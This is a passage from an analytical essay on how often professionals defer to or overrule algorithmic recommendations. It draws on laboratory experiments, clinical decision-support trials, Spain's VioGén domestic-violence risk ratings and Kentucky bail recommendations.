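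On average, staff solved as many problems with the tool as without it. Those with moderate experience did significantly better with it, the most experienced did about the same, and the least experienced did worse. Records of their selections showed that both the least and the most experienced tended to ignore correct advice. Interviews suggested that novices could not tell which suggestions were good. The most experienced trusted their own understanding of the company's systems and felt they would be held responsible for any unintended damage if they accepted the tool's advice.

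The company could not assign experience at random, and it gave senior and junior staff different problems. But Allen and Choudhury found the same pattern when they looked only at mid-level staff, who all received problems from the same pool, so the difference in problems is less likely to explain the result. It is less certain why each group ignored the tool, because the explanation relies partly on what people said about their own motives.

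The most experienced staff said they feared being wrong after following the tool, whereas the extra-loss model discussed earlier assumes that professionals fear being wrong after overruling one. Accountability alone therefore doesn't make people comply. Its effect depends on whether they expect more blame for accepting bad advice or for rejecting good advice. Nothing suggests that the company would have excused an engineer because an experimental tool had recommended the mistake.

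Resistance can't fully explain why experts benefit less from AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The specialists may have dismissed the suggestions, or they may have already known the information in them.

### Does lack of time make professionals comply?

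A caseworker with 40 files on her desk may accept a recommendation simply because she doesn't have time to check it, even if she neither fears blame nor trusts the advice too much. Warnings about time pressure are common. An editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* predicts that it will make clinicians' automation errors worse. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews that found automation bias more common in decisions made under time pressure.

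The pathology experiment tested time pressure directly, and the effect was small. With the ten-second countdown, average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Participants gave up a right judgment for wrong advice 19 times out of 280, both with and without the countdown. Their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

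Even the small rise in reliance may not reflect a bias. The countdown made participants' unaided estimates less accurate, while the AI was as accurate as before, so it made sense to rely on it more. Hurried estimates may also vary more from one attempt to the next, and the measure of reliance can count some of this random variation as movement towards the AI's advice.

Earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people depend more or less on automation, and Rosbach and colleagues cite one study with each result. This may be because advice can either save time or take it up. A rating already on the screen offers a quick answer, but someone confident in her first impression may skip advice that she has to read and compare with the evidence. Kahn and colleagues' participants had only seconds to identify each aircraft, yet they seldom followed wrong advice in the easier rounds.

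A countdown also does not reproduce a heavy workload well, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. It limits the time for one case, but participants gain nothing by finishing early. In a queue, every minute spent on one case delays the others. *Algorithm Reliance* draws on research into this problem in hospitals and call centres, as well as on research into algorithm aversion. A countdown and a queue could have very different effects. Under the countdown, the pathologists still had to look at each image and enter an estimate, whereas an overworked official may be able to accept a recommendation without opening the file.

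An official who accepts a recommendation without assessing the case herself never discovers that she disagrees. She could therefore defer often without suppressing any doubts. This explanation can be tested in the workplace. If lack of time is the main cause of compliance, the same professionals should overrule more recommendations on quiet days than on busy ones, provided that the cases are similar. If they comply because they fear blame for overruling, extra time should make less difference.

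### Compliance without an institution

When professionals form their own judgment first and no institution backs the advice, they tend to follow it too little. The endoscopists are the clearest example, because their counts separate good advice from bad and show that they would have done better by following the AI more often. The recruiters and bankers also underused good advice, though they did not have to record a decision first. But the Swedish participants gave way in about half of their disagreements with the AI, and the radiologists followed wrong suggestions too often to be easily called cautious.

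The endoscopists deferred to the advice in 34% of disagreements, far below the 77% to 90% that may apply to police officers in Spain. If the difference is real, it suggests that working conditions increase deference, for example through a default, a fear of blame or a workload that makes checking impossible. Being a professional does not seem to explain the higher rate on its own, since professionals in experiments are often no more deferential than lay people.

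The results for radiologists complicate this argument. Wrong suggestions may have overturned up to three-quarters of the ratings that inexperienced radiologists would otherwise have got right, which is close to the bottom of the range for Spain. No employer or law required the radiologists to follow the suggestions. Seeing a credible recommendation before making up their minds may therefore produce much of the compliance that we might otherwise attribute to the institutions people work in. Spanish officers fill in the questionnaire before they see the score, so they can form a view first, but they may not commit to one.

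The experiments also suggest why institutional backing could matter more than the quality of the advice. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the recruiters and bankers, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. In the experiment, the grades came from researchers, and the professionals mostly ignored them. If the same grades had been company policy, some of them might have followed advice they still considered poor.

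## Experiments on requested and unrequested advice

Professionals might comply with algorithms more than participants in the best-known experiments on aversion because those participants were free to refuse the algorithm, while professionals rarely choose the ones they work with. But advice can be imposed in three different ways: people can be given a tool they didn't choose, shown advice they didn't ask for on a particular case, or required to follow that advice.

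| Situation | Chose to have the tool | Asked for advice on this case | May depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant in the 2015 experiments who bets on the model | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor whose clinic installs a drug checker that runs only when she clicks a button | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish police officer with a VioGén score | No | No | Yes |

The participant and the police officer differ in two of these respects, so comparing them can't show which one matters.

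There are two reasons people might follow advice more often when they have asked for it. Someone who has taken the trouble to ask may feel committed to using the answer. Or people may ask mainly when they are unsure, and unsure people may follow advice more readily whether or not they asked for it. In that case, the higher compliance is due to selection rather than to asking itself.

Imposing advice could also make people either less or more likely to follow it. They may resist it, a reaction psychologists call reactance. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites evidence that unrequested advice can provoke reactance when it contradicts a person's first idea. But when an employer puts a score on every file, a caseworker may follow it because she thinks her managers expect her to.

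### The right to adjust a forecast

After their first experiments on aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to forecast how 20 American high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants learned that a statistical model based on the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accurate forecasts.

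The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three of the groups chose between the model's forecasts and their own for all 20 students. If they chose the model, the first group had to accept its forecasts unchanged, the second could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and the third could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Participants in the fourth group saw the model's forecast for every student without having to make this choice, and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

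A second experiment, with 1,040 people online, used the airline passenger task. A third, with 816 people online, used the maths test again and varied how far participants could adjust the forecasts. The table shows the share who chose the model.

| Task | No changes allowed | Small change to every forecast | Any change to 10 of 20 forecasts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths test, laboratory | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
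| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Maths test, online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles) | – |
| | | 71% (up to 5 percentiles) | – |
| | | 68% (up to 2 percentiles) | – |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts raised the share who chose the model by 21 to 44 percentage points, and the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. People also adjusted less than they were allowed to. In the third experiment, those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3. A formal right to overrule a tool may therefore make people more willing to accept it, even if they seldom use that right fully. But the people who chose the model probably trusted it more than those who refused it, so their small adjustments may not be typical.

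This problem does not affect the laboratory group that had to see the model's forecasts, because its members did not select themselves. Their forecasts were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for the no-changes group, who forecast without seeing the model's figures. In the airline task the distances were 2.6 and 7.9 ranks. Two-thirds of the laboratory participants refused to use the model when they had to accept all its forecasts unchanged, but similar people stayed fairly close to it when its forecast appeared with each case. They were also more accurate than the no-changes group, so they did not defer to the model too much.

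In a fourth experiment, with 818 people online, Dietvorst and colleagues required about half the participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged for ten students, while the others could adjust them, either freely or by up to 10 percentiles. Participants then learned how large the errors had been. Only those who had been unable to make changes became significantly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it, although their results were slightly better. When participants chose a method for ten more students, 12% of this group chose the unchanged model, compared with 30% of the others. In every group, the most popular choice was a model they could adjust.

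Being forced to use the model therefore seems to have increased aversion to it. However, participants who had to use the model unchanged only looked at its forecasts, whereas the others also made their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that making forecasts may have taught people how difficult the task was. The experiment also didn't test how people respond to a compulsory tool that they may overrule, since participants who had to use the model couldn't overrule it.

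### Adopting an algorithm and then adjusting it

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied adoption and adjustment in the same experiment. They gave the maths test task to 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Before each of four blocks of five forecasts, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew both sources' estimates were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some participants had to use the chosen source's estimate as their final answer, while others could adjust it without limit.

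Participants who delegated the decision completely chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting participants make adjustments raised this by 7 percentage points. On the strict definition, choosing a person over an equally accurate algorithm counts as aversion, but indifferent people would have chosen the person half the time. These participants therefore preferred the algorithm on average.

The 7-point rise is much smaller than the increases in the earlier experiments. One reason may be that participants could also adjust the other person's estimates, so being adjustable gave the algorithm no advantage. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the alternative to the model was the participant's own judgment. Much of the effect there may have come from participants wanting some say in the result, which they might also want with a human adviser's forecast.

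Participants adjusted 63% of the estimates they received, and did so equally often whether the source was the algorithm or a person. Their changes averaged about 11 percentiles, but were about 0.9 percentiles smaller for the algorithm's estimates. Sele and Chugunova interpret the smaller changes as automation bias, since the two sources' estimates were nearly identical. Participants were thus willing to use the algorithm and deferred to it slightly more than to a person, but they still readily changed its estimates.

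Participants changed nearly two-thirds of the estimates, even though each one was already filled in and they could accept it without doing anything. A default alone therefore does not guarantee near-universal acceptance, at least when people can make a small change instead of rejecting the advice outright.

The adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of the least accurate estimates and 64% of the others, which Sele and Chugunova take as a sign that human monitors fail to catch large errors. But the participants received no feedback and had only the facts that the model had already used, so they may have had no way to recognise a large error, unlike a police officer who has spoken to the victim.

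The experiment also compared chosen and imposed sources. Participants who could adjust the estimates had a 40% chance of receiving them from the source they had not chosen. They adjusted 65% of estimates from an imposed source and 62% from a chosen one, a difference that disappeared in some analyses. The adjustments were about equally large and accurate. Because a lottery decided who got their choice, this is good evidence that choosing a source does little to change how people treat its advice. It doesn't show what happens when an employer imposes a tool, since participants knew about the lottery in advance and no superior expected them to agree.

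### Asking for advice on a particular case

*To Trust or to Think* reports an experiment in which some people had to ask for each AI suggestion. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to lower the carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds.

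When the AI was wrong, participants chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 48% of the time in the three slower designs combined. The share who found the right ingredient was 8% with immediate advice and 27% with the slower designs, compared with 49% among people who had no AI. Wrong advice therefore reduced accuracy in both cases, and reduced it more when it appeared immediately. This is the opposite of what reactance would predict.

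The improvement may not have come from the button, because only one of the three slower designs used it and the three did not differ significantly from one another. The button could also have worked by reducing how many people saw the advice, without making those who clicked any more critical of it. Such designs do not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs intended to make people think harder failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. That task is closer to the work of a police officer assessing a threat.

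*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) provides direct evidence that people who ask for advice differ from those who don't. Its 200 participants could request advice from an AI on four occasions, and did so 81% of the time. They asked more often if they had little confidence in themselves or a lot in the AI, and the same beliefs predicted how closely their final plans resembled the AI's advice. People would therefore comply with requested advice more often than with unrequested advice even if asking had no effect.

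People also ask for advice for reasons other than uncertainty. The experiments in *Is it auto or manual* used a task with moving dots, in which people were right about 95% of the time on easy trials and 55% on hard ones. When the algorithm's accuracy was 80% instead of 70%, participants requested its advice more often on easy trials, where they seemed not to need it. In a separate experiment, the advice loaded automatically after 1.8 or 2.8 seconds. With the shorter wait, participants more often looked at the recommendation and then disagreed with it. The two experiments don't directly compare requested with automatic advice, but they suggest that when advice takes little time to see, people more often see advice they will reject.

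How often people request advice also depends on how severe the case is and what is at stake. Radiology residents in *Upskilling or deskilling* asked for an AI's help with 70% of chest X-rays, but less often with the most severe cases. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants requested AI advice substantially less often when money was at stake. Professionals facing serious decisions might therefore ask for less advice than participants in a low-stakes experiment.

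There is weaker evidence that asking for advice commits people to following it. *Explaining Away AI Insights*, from Smith School of Business, describes an experiment in which 363 business students set a rental price, received a recommended price and could request an explanation. About half requested one, and many of those still kept their original price. Requesting an explanation did not seem to commit them to the recommendation, though it is not the same as requesting advice.

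### Doctors with on-demand and automatic advice

Medical software lets researchers compare the two kinds of advice in real work. In *A Randomized Trial of the Effectiveness of On-demand versus Computer-triggered Drug Decision Support* (2008), Tamblyn, Huang and colleagues randomly assigned 28 family doctors in Montreal to one of two systems. Both checked prescriptions for problems such as excessive doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. One showed warnings automatically, and the other showed them only when the doctor requested a review. Doctors in both groups could choose how serious a problem had to be before the system showed it.

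| | On demand | Automatic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Problems the software identified | 4,445 | 6,505 |
| Problems the doctors saw | 41 | 668 |
| Problems the doctors acted on | 31 | 81 |
| Share acted on, of problems seen | 75.6% | 12.1% |
| Share acted on, of all problems | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Doctors were six times as likely to change a prescription after seeing a warning they had requested as after seeing an automatic one. However, automatic advice led to changes for a larger share of all the problems the software identified. By the end of the trial, the overall frequency of prescribing problems did not differ significantly between the groups.

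Selection could produce the whole gap between 76% and 12%, even if asking for a warning made no doctor more likely to act on it. The trial randomised the doctors, but those with the on-demand system chose which warnings to see. Suppose the doctors with automatic warnings would have asked about the same 0.9% of problems as the on-demand group. That would be about 60 of the 668 warnings they saw. If they acted on 76% of those 60 and 6% of the rest, their overall rate would be 12%.

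Comparing all eligible patients avoids that problem, because it includes those whose doctors did not seek advice. Van Wyk, van Wijk and colleagues (2008), in *Electronic alerts versus on-demand decision support to improve dyslipidemia treatment*, made this comparison in 38 Dutch general practices. The software helped doctors identify and treat patients with unhealthy blood fat levels.

| Software | Eligible patients screened | Eligible patients treated |
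|---|---:|---:|
| Automatic alerts | 65% | 66% |
| Advice on demand | 35% | 40% |
| None | 25% | 36% |

Automatic alerts clearly increased screening and treatment, but the smaller gains with on-demand advice could be due to chance. Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions with computerised clinical decision support*, found a similar pattern across three studies. Doctors followed recommended practice more often when advice was automatic, by a median of 22 percentage points, though the reviewers had low certainty in this evidence. Requiring doctors to respond to the advice made little or no difference.

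Unrequested advice does not always change decisions. In a trial with 82 American cardiologists, summarised in SPS's *Effect of Passive Choice and Active Choice Interventions*, some doctors had to open an alert themselves, while others received a prompt that interrupted them until they accepted or declined statin treatment. Neither the alert nor the prompt significantly changed statin prescribing overall, though the prompt led to more optimal doses for patients with diseased arteries.

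These trials show that automatic delivery can get advice to more doctors and so change more decisions, but they don't show that doctors who disagree with advice are more likely to follow it if they didn't ask for it.

### Selection at work

Outside trials, a tool's output can influence when people use it. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see whether the AI had labelled a mammogram normal before deciding whether to read it in the AI-supported viewer. Some read the "normal" examinations there and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because switching made it easier to discuss cases with colleagues, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

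A simple comparison would have been misleading in such a system because the examinations read with AI would include disproportionately many apparently healthy women, on whom the radiologist and the AI would usually agree. The radiologists might look highly compliant, and their patients unusually healthy, even if the AI had influenced nobody.

Comparing voluntary and compulsory tools raises a similar difficulty. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems*, pooled 55 studies of voluntary medical systems and found that clinicians used them at about 34% of opportunities. Only 12% of otherwise eligible studies reported usage. Compulsory tools also reach the cases in which clinicians would have ignored a voluntary one. If clinicians find the advice less useful or trust it less in those cases, compulsory tools should have higher override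 rates than voluntary ones.

This makes the high acceptance of compulsory police scores harder to explain. The fact that the scores are unrequested doesn't explain it either, because the Montreal doctors did not request their automatic warnings and acted on only 12% of those they saw. A warning usually objects to something the doctor has prescribed, so that figure is close to a deference rate. It is far below the 77% to 90% that may apply in Spain. However, many of the warnings may have been clinically unimportant, so the doctors were not necessarily wrong to ignore them.

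An employer's expectations could still increase compliance, but none of these experiments isolates that effect. The reviews by Van de Velde and colleagues and Kouri and colleagues can't isolate it either, because both covered only voluntary systems. A direct test would give officers the same scores and the same right to overrule them, but randomly vary whether officers believed their managers required the tool or just made it available. Every officer would need to see the score in every case, because otherwise those who chose to look would again differ from those who did not.

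## Records of how often professionals overrule deployed systems

Spanish police officers accepted about 95% of the ratings produced by the VioGén system, which is the best-known evidence that professionals rarely overrule an algorithm at work. The figure is older than most accounts suggest, and officers can change a rating in only one direction. Both facts affect what the figure shows about deference.

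### A figure from 2014

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes the acceptance rate from a 2014 doctoral thesis by Zurita Bayona. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had to study VioGén from outside because the Interior Ministry did not give it the data.

Later accounts make the figure of roughly 95% look newer and better supported than it is. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) presents it as a finding of Eticas' audit. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) attributes it to external audits and reports from police stations, but cites only Eticas. The closest to separate support is a 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, in which officials also put the rate at about 95%, though they may have either made a new count or repeated the old one.

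Eticas also describes the 95% figure in two ways, usually as the share of cases in which officers kept the rating, but in one place as the share of officers who did not change it. The difference matters because a 5% share of changed ratings could come from every officer changing one rating in 20, whereas a 5% share of officers would mean that the rest never overruled the system. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also describes the figure as a share of cases, which is probably the right reading.

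VioGén has changed a great deal since 2014. Its developers used data from late 2015 to build one later version of the questionnaire, and introduced another in March 2019. The mix of ratings among active cases has changed too, according to government statistics that Eticas collected:

| Rating | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No risk appreciated | 68.05% | 45.30% |
| Low | 26.11% | 41.82% |
| Medium | 5.63% | 12.02% |
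| High | 0.19% | 0.83% |
| Extreme | 0.01% | 0.02% |

An officer who nearly always accepted the ratings in 2014 might not accept today's as readily, or might have less reason to change them.

The rate also depends on which assessments it covers. Police assess each woman when a case begins and again at intervals. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the part of the Interior Ministry that sets the rules for VioGén, reports that by January 2025 they had made more than 7.1 million assessments for about 831,500 women, an average of between eight and nine per woman. If the 95% includes follow-up assessments, some of the agreement comes from cases in which little had happened since the previous assessment.

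### Officers can raise a rating but not lower it

Eticas reported in 2022 that officers could raise VioGén's rating but not lower it, and the ministry kept this rule in 2025. An officer who thinks a rating is too high therefore has to accept it, and her acceptance looks the same in the records as agreement.

Suppose an officer can raise a rating but the rules don't let her lower it. Out of 1,000 cases, she thinks the rating is too low in 100 and too high in another 100, and she raises 50. Her override rate is 5%. She left the rating unchanged in 150 cases where she disagreed with it, but only 50 of those were by choice, because she wasn't allowed to lower the other 100.

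This weakens the earlier estimate that Spanish officers may defer in 77% to 90% of disagreements. That estimate assumed officers would disagree with the system in 22% to 49% of cases, as people in experiments did, and could act on every disagreement. The table shows how often officers would have chosen to defer if they could only raise ratings.

| Share of cases in which officers disagree | If they always think the rating too low | If they think it too high half the time |
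|---|---:|---:|
| 22% | 77% | 55% |
| 49% | 90% | 80% |

Even the lower figures are well above the 29% to 34% found in several of the experiments. But 55% is close to the rate among the Swedish physicians and students who diagnosed ear infections, so the gap between workplace and laboratory could be much smaller than it first seemed.

The rule may not yet have applied when Zurita Bayona collected the data. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by VioGén's developers, describes a general type of risk tool that lets professionals raise or lower a rating if they give reasons. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm rated a woman's risk as low and officers lowered it one level, to "not appreciated", without making further inquiries. In September 2020 a court ruled against the Interior Ministry over the poor protection she had received.

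This is probably the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband killed her in 2016, about a month after she reported him. The Star attributes the "negligible" rating to VioGén and reports that a judge cited it when refusing her a restraining order. If the cases are the same, what looks like the algorithm's failure was partly a harmful override by the police. It would also mean that officers could lower ratings in practice at that time, whatever the rules, so the 77% to 90% range would need less correction.

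### Judgment that enters through the questionnaire

Officers influence the rating before they see it, because the questions require them to judge such things as whether the man has shown extreme jealousy or whether his threats have become worse. The developers' book gives a correlation of 0.73 between different assessors using the initial questionnaire, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Two officers can therefore produce different ratings for the same woman without either overruling the system.

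A single answer can change the risk level. In the version based on the 2015 data, each risk factor added points, and a total above 21.886 meant medium risk instead of low. According to Eticas, a mental disorder in the aggressor added 3 points. A woman whose other answers added up to 20 would therefore have been rated medium risk instead of low if the officer recorded a disorder.

An officer who thinks a rating is too low could therefore change a doubtful answer instead of overruling the result. The rules make this easy, because officers may complete the initial questionnaire as many times as necessary within 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the police report. The ministry allows this so that officers can replace "don't know" answers with better information. But if an officer changed an answer to get the rating she wanted, the final record would show an accepted rating, so the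 acceptance rate doesn't show how often this happens.

A rating can also change without an override when new information is entered in the questionnaire. A woman named Luz told The Star that police repeatedly rated her at low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

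The rating also comes in broad levels, which hide smaller disagreements. In the version with the 21.886 threshold, totals of 10 and 21 both counted as low risk, so an officer could think a woman with a total of 10 was in as much danger as one with a total of 21 and still agree with the low rating.

Since 2019 the software has also calculated the danger of a lethal attack, and the result can raise the rating automatically. AlgorithmWatch reports that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled with the new version. Some of these may be cases in which an officer would previously have had to raise the rating.

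### Rules and workload that discourage changes

VioGén's rules give officers limited grounds for overruling it. Officers may raise a rating if they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not reflect. An officer who thinks the formula gives too little weight to a death threat does not clearly meet this condition, because the questionnaire already covers threats. In their book, the developers advise taking care to keep professional judgment from contaminating the estimates of such tools. A low override rate is therefore partly what the designers intended.

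A higher rating also means more work for the police. The rules of the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad require protection measures at each level. If the police lack the means to provide them, the officer must tell her superiors and record the problem. The police must also notify the judge and the prosecutor when a follow-up assessment raises the level, but not when it stays the same.

The time between assessments also shortens. The Star reports that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. The table shows how many routine assessments an officer responsible for 100 women would have to make each day if all of them had the same rating.

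| Rating | Next assessment due within | Assessments per day for 100 women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low, no court measures in force | 90 days | 1.1 |
| Low, court measures in force | 60 days | 1.7 |
| Medium | 30 days | 3.3 |
| High | 7 days | 14.3 |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 33.3 |

Raising one woman's rating from low to medium adds little to an officer's workload, but doing so routinely could double or triple it. The designers also considered the resources available for protection when they set the thresholds between levels, so a rating reflects partly how dangerous a case is and partly how many women the police can protect.

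Officers may rely on the ratings more when their workload rises. Eticas cites Estévez Mendoza's observation that they did so when the pandemic gave them more work. But the pandemic also changed the cases that reached the police and how officers could investigate them, so workload may not be the only reason. Martínez Cristóbal, citing Eticas, adds that officers must write extra reports to justify disagreeing with the system.

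Fear of blame is a less convincing explanation here because officers can raise an abuser's alert level but not lower it. Martínez Cristóbal's argument concerns lowering the level, where the official will take all the blame if the abuser attacks again. If officers raise the level unnecessarily, no attack follows, and it may look as though the protection worked. In terms of the extra-loss model discussed earlier, they have little to fear from being wrong after raising a rating. The work of raising it is a fixed loss, which they bear whether they are right or wrong.

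The argument better fits RisCanvi, the risk tool used in Catalan prisons, where departing from a high rating can mean granting leave to a prisoner who then reoffends. The same fear could make a prison official follow a high rating and a police officer overrule a low one.

Police and government officials told the New York Times that Spanish officers were sceptical of VioGén at first, but that the system soon became part of everyday work. Its routine use doesn't show that officers came to trust it, since they could have remained sceptical and stopped acting on their doubts.

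### Whether officers were right to accept the ratings

High acceptance would be reasonable if the ratings were usually better than the officers' own judgment. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2017 study by VioGén's developers in which the area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.658 to 0.8. This is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who suffers another attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. VioGén was therefore informative, but far enough from perfect that an officer with good information could do better.

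According to Interior Ministry figures in The Star, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. An officer who accepted these ratings would therefore usually see no new report, which could strengthen her trust in them even though some women do not report further violence. The worst errors are so rare that many officers will never encounter one. About 0.03% of the women assessed since 2007, or roughly one in 3,300, were later killed.

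The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after an assessment and found that VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, which would be 22%, but 247 is the total number killed, and the ministry did not disclose all their ratings.

That is a serious failure rate for the women concerned, but it doesn't mean the ratings were worthless. In 2024, 83% of active cases had one of the two lowest ratings, a larger share than among women who were later killed. The comparison is rough, because the killings took place over many years and some happened long after the first assessment.

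Some individual cases suggest that officers accepted ratings despite strong evidence of danger. In 2018 a psychologist in Castellón gave the police recordings of her husband threatening that the family would "all end up dead". The officer's report rated the risk as low. Seven months later her husband killed their two daughters. At the time, VioGén took little account of danger to children, so its formula was poorly designed to use the information the officer had.

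Such cases suggest that professionals cannot be relied on to reject a tool's most obvious mistakes. But they became known because they ended in deaths, so they don't show how often officers accept a rating that they should have raised. Comparing the outcomes of raised and unraised ratings would not show this either, because women with higher ratings receive more protection. If few of the women whose ratings were raised were attacked again, the officers might have been too cautious, or the protection might have worked.

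### What the 2025 overhaul changed

VioGén 2 took effect on 30 June 2025. It no longer has a "no risk appreciated" level, so low is now the lowest rating. The ministry acknowledged that the old label was misleading, because some women who received it later suffered serious assaults. The Star reports that police must also enter more information about each woman, which officials expect to make the ratings more accurate.

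The new rules only partly support Sanz Gallardo's view that the reform gives officers more room to use their own judgment. Officers will put more of what they know into the questionnaire, but they still cannot lower a rating, and protection measures remain compulsory at every level.

The reform could itself reduce the recorded override rate, so a future acceptance rate of 97%, for example, would not show that officers had become less willing to disagree. In 2021, 45% of active cases had the rating that no longer exists. An officer who would once have raised such a case to low now has nothing to change. If the extra questions make the ratings better, officers will also have fewer reasons to overrule them.

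### When doing nothing means ignoring the advice

Martínez Cristóbal writes that workers in the public and private sectors tend to accept algorithmic recommendations 70% to 90% of the time, even when the errors are obvious. Drug warnings are an exception. Doctors in the Montreal trial overruled 88% of the automatic warnings they saw.

The doctors and the Spanish police may both simply have been keeping the default, even though the doctors usually overrode the system and the police usually accepted it. VioGén assigns its rating automatically, and the rating stands unless an officer raises it. A drug warning interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a prescription, and the prescription stands unless she changes it. The police left the existing decision in place about 95% of the time and the doctors 88% of the time.

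But the default can't be the whole explanation. In the same trial, doctors acted on most of the warnings they had requested, even though their prescriptions would also have stood if they had done nothing. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment changed most of their pre-filled estimates, but changing a number slightly is easier than moving a woman to a higher level of police protection. The effect of a default may depend on how much work it takes to change it.

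Professionals sometimes use their own judgment even when a default has official backing. Call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the highest scores, yet they were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They must have had other information about the families that helped them recognise at least some of the errors.

Overriding an algorithm more often does not necessarily improve decisions, since 90% of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

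The table compares the systems for which the default is clear.

| System | How often professionals overruled it | If they did nothing | How errors could come to light | Official backing | Requested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | About 5% of ratings | The rating stood | New reports of violence and later assessments | Ministry rules and compulsory protection measures | No |
| Allegheny hotline, highest scores | More often when the score was wrong | An investigation went ahead | What investigators found | Supervisor's approval needed to depart from it | No |
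| Montreal drug checker, automatic | 88% of warnings seen | The prescription stood | Harm to the patient | Software supplied for a trial | No |
| Montreal drug checker, on demand | 24% of warnings seen | The prescription stood | Harm to the patient | Software supplied for a trial | Yes |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the default. VioGén and the automatic drug warnings also differ in their official backing, the seriousness of the cases and the usefulness of the advice. Their override rates don't measure the same thing either, because VioGén's includes cases in which the officer agreed with the tool. The two Montreal systems had the same default, but the doctors who requested warnings chose which cases to request them for.

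A fair test would change only the default. Some officers, chosen at random, would see VioGén's rating already entered, as they do now. The others would see the rating beside an empty field and have to enter a level themselves. Both groups would have the same right to depart from the rating, and each level would require the same work in both groups. If the second group departed from the rating much more often, the default would be responsible for the difference.

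Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by The Star, suggests that people should give their own decision before they see the algorithm's. If officers did this, there would be a record of every disagreement, including those in which they thought the rating was too high. Researchers could then calculate how often officers defer to the algorithm instead of inferring it from the 95% figure, though deciding first might make officers less willing to defer.

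## Natural experiments on official recommendations

A Spanish police officer who keeps a "medium" rating may be persuaded by the estimate of danger, or she may be going along with her ministry. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from override records, because she receives the prediction and the official backing together. To separate their effects, researchers need a case in which one changes and the other stays the same.

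In a natural experiment, an event that the researchers did not arrange affects some decisions and leaves similar ones alone. Legislatures and government agencies sometimes create these experiments by accident. If a recommendation appears where there was none, and professionals already had the prediction behind it, any change in their decisions must come from something other than new information about the case.

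### Kentucky judges and money bail

The clearest example is Albright (2025), *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, which analysed about 131,000 cases in which Kentucky district judges set bail between March 2011 and June 2013. The judges could release a defendant without requiring money, require money, or order detention. Defendants required to pay money often end up in jail. The Minneapolis Fed describes a Kentucky defendant, Keith White, who could not pay $7,500 bail in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

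Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer telephoned a judge, who decided in a few minutes. The officer had already completed a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added 7 points and a prior felony conviction added 1. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the score.

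On 8 June 2011 a new law, intended to reduce the jail population, recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The legislature was asking for a big change. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only about a third. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, rather than all scores below 14. The cut-off was therefore a policy choice, and the same checklist could have supported many others.

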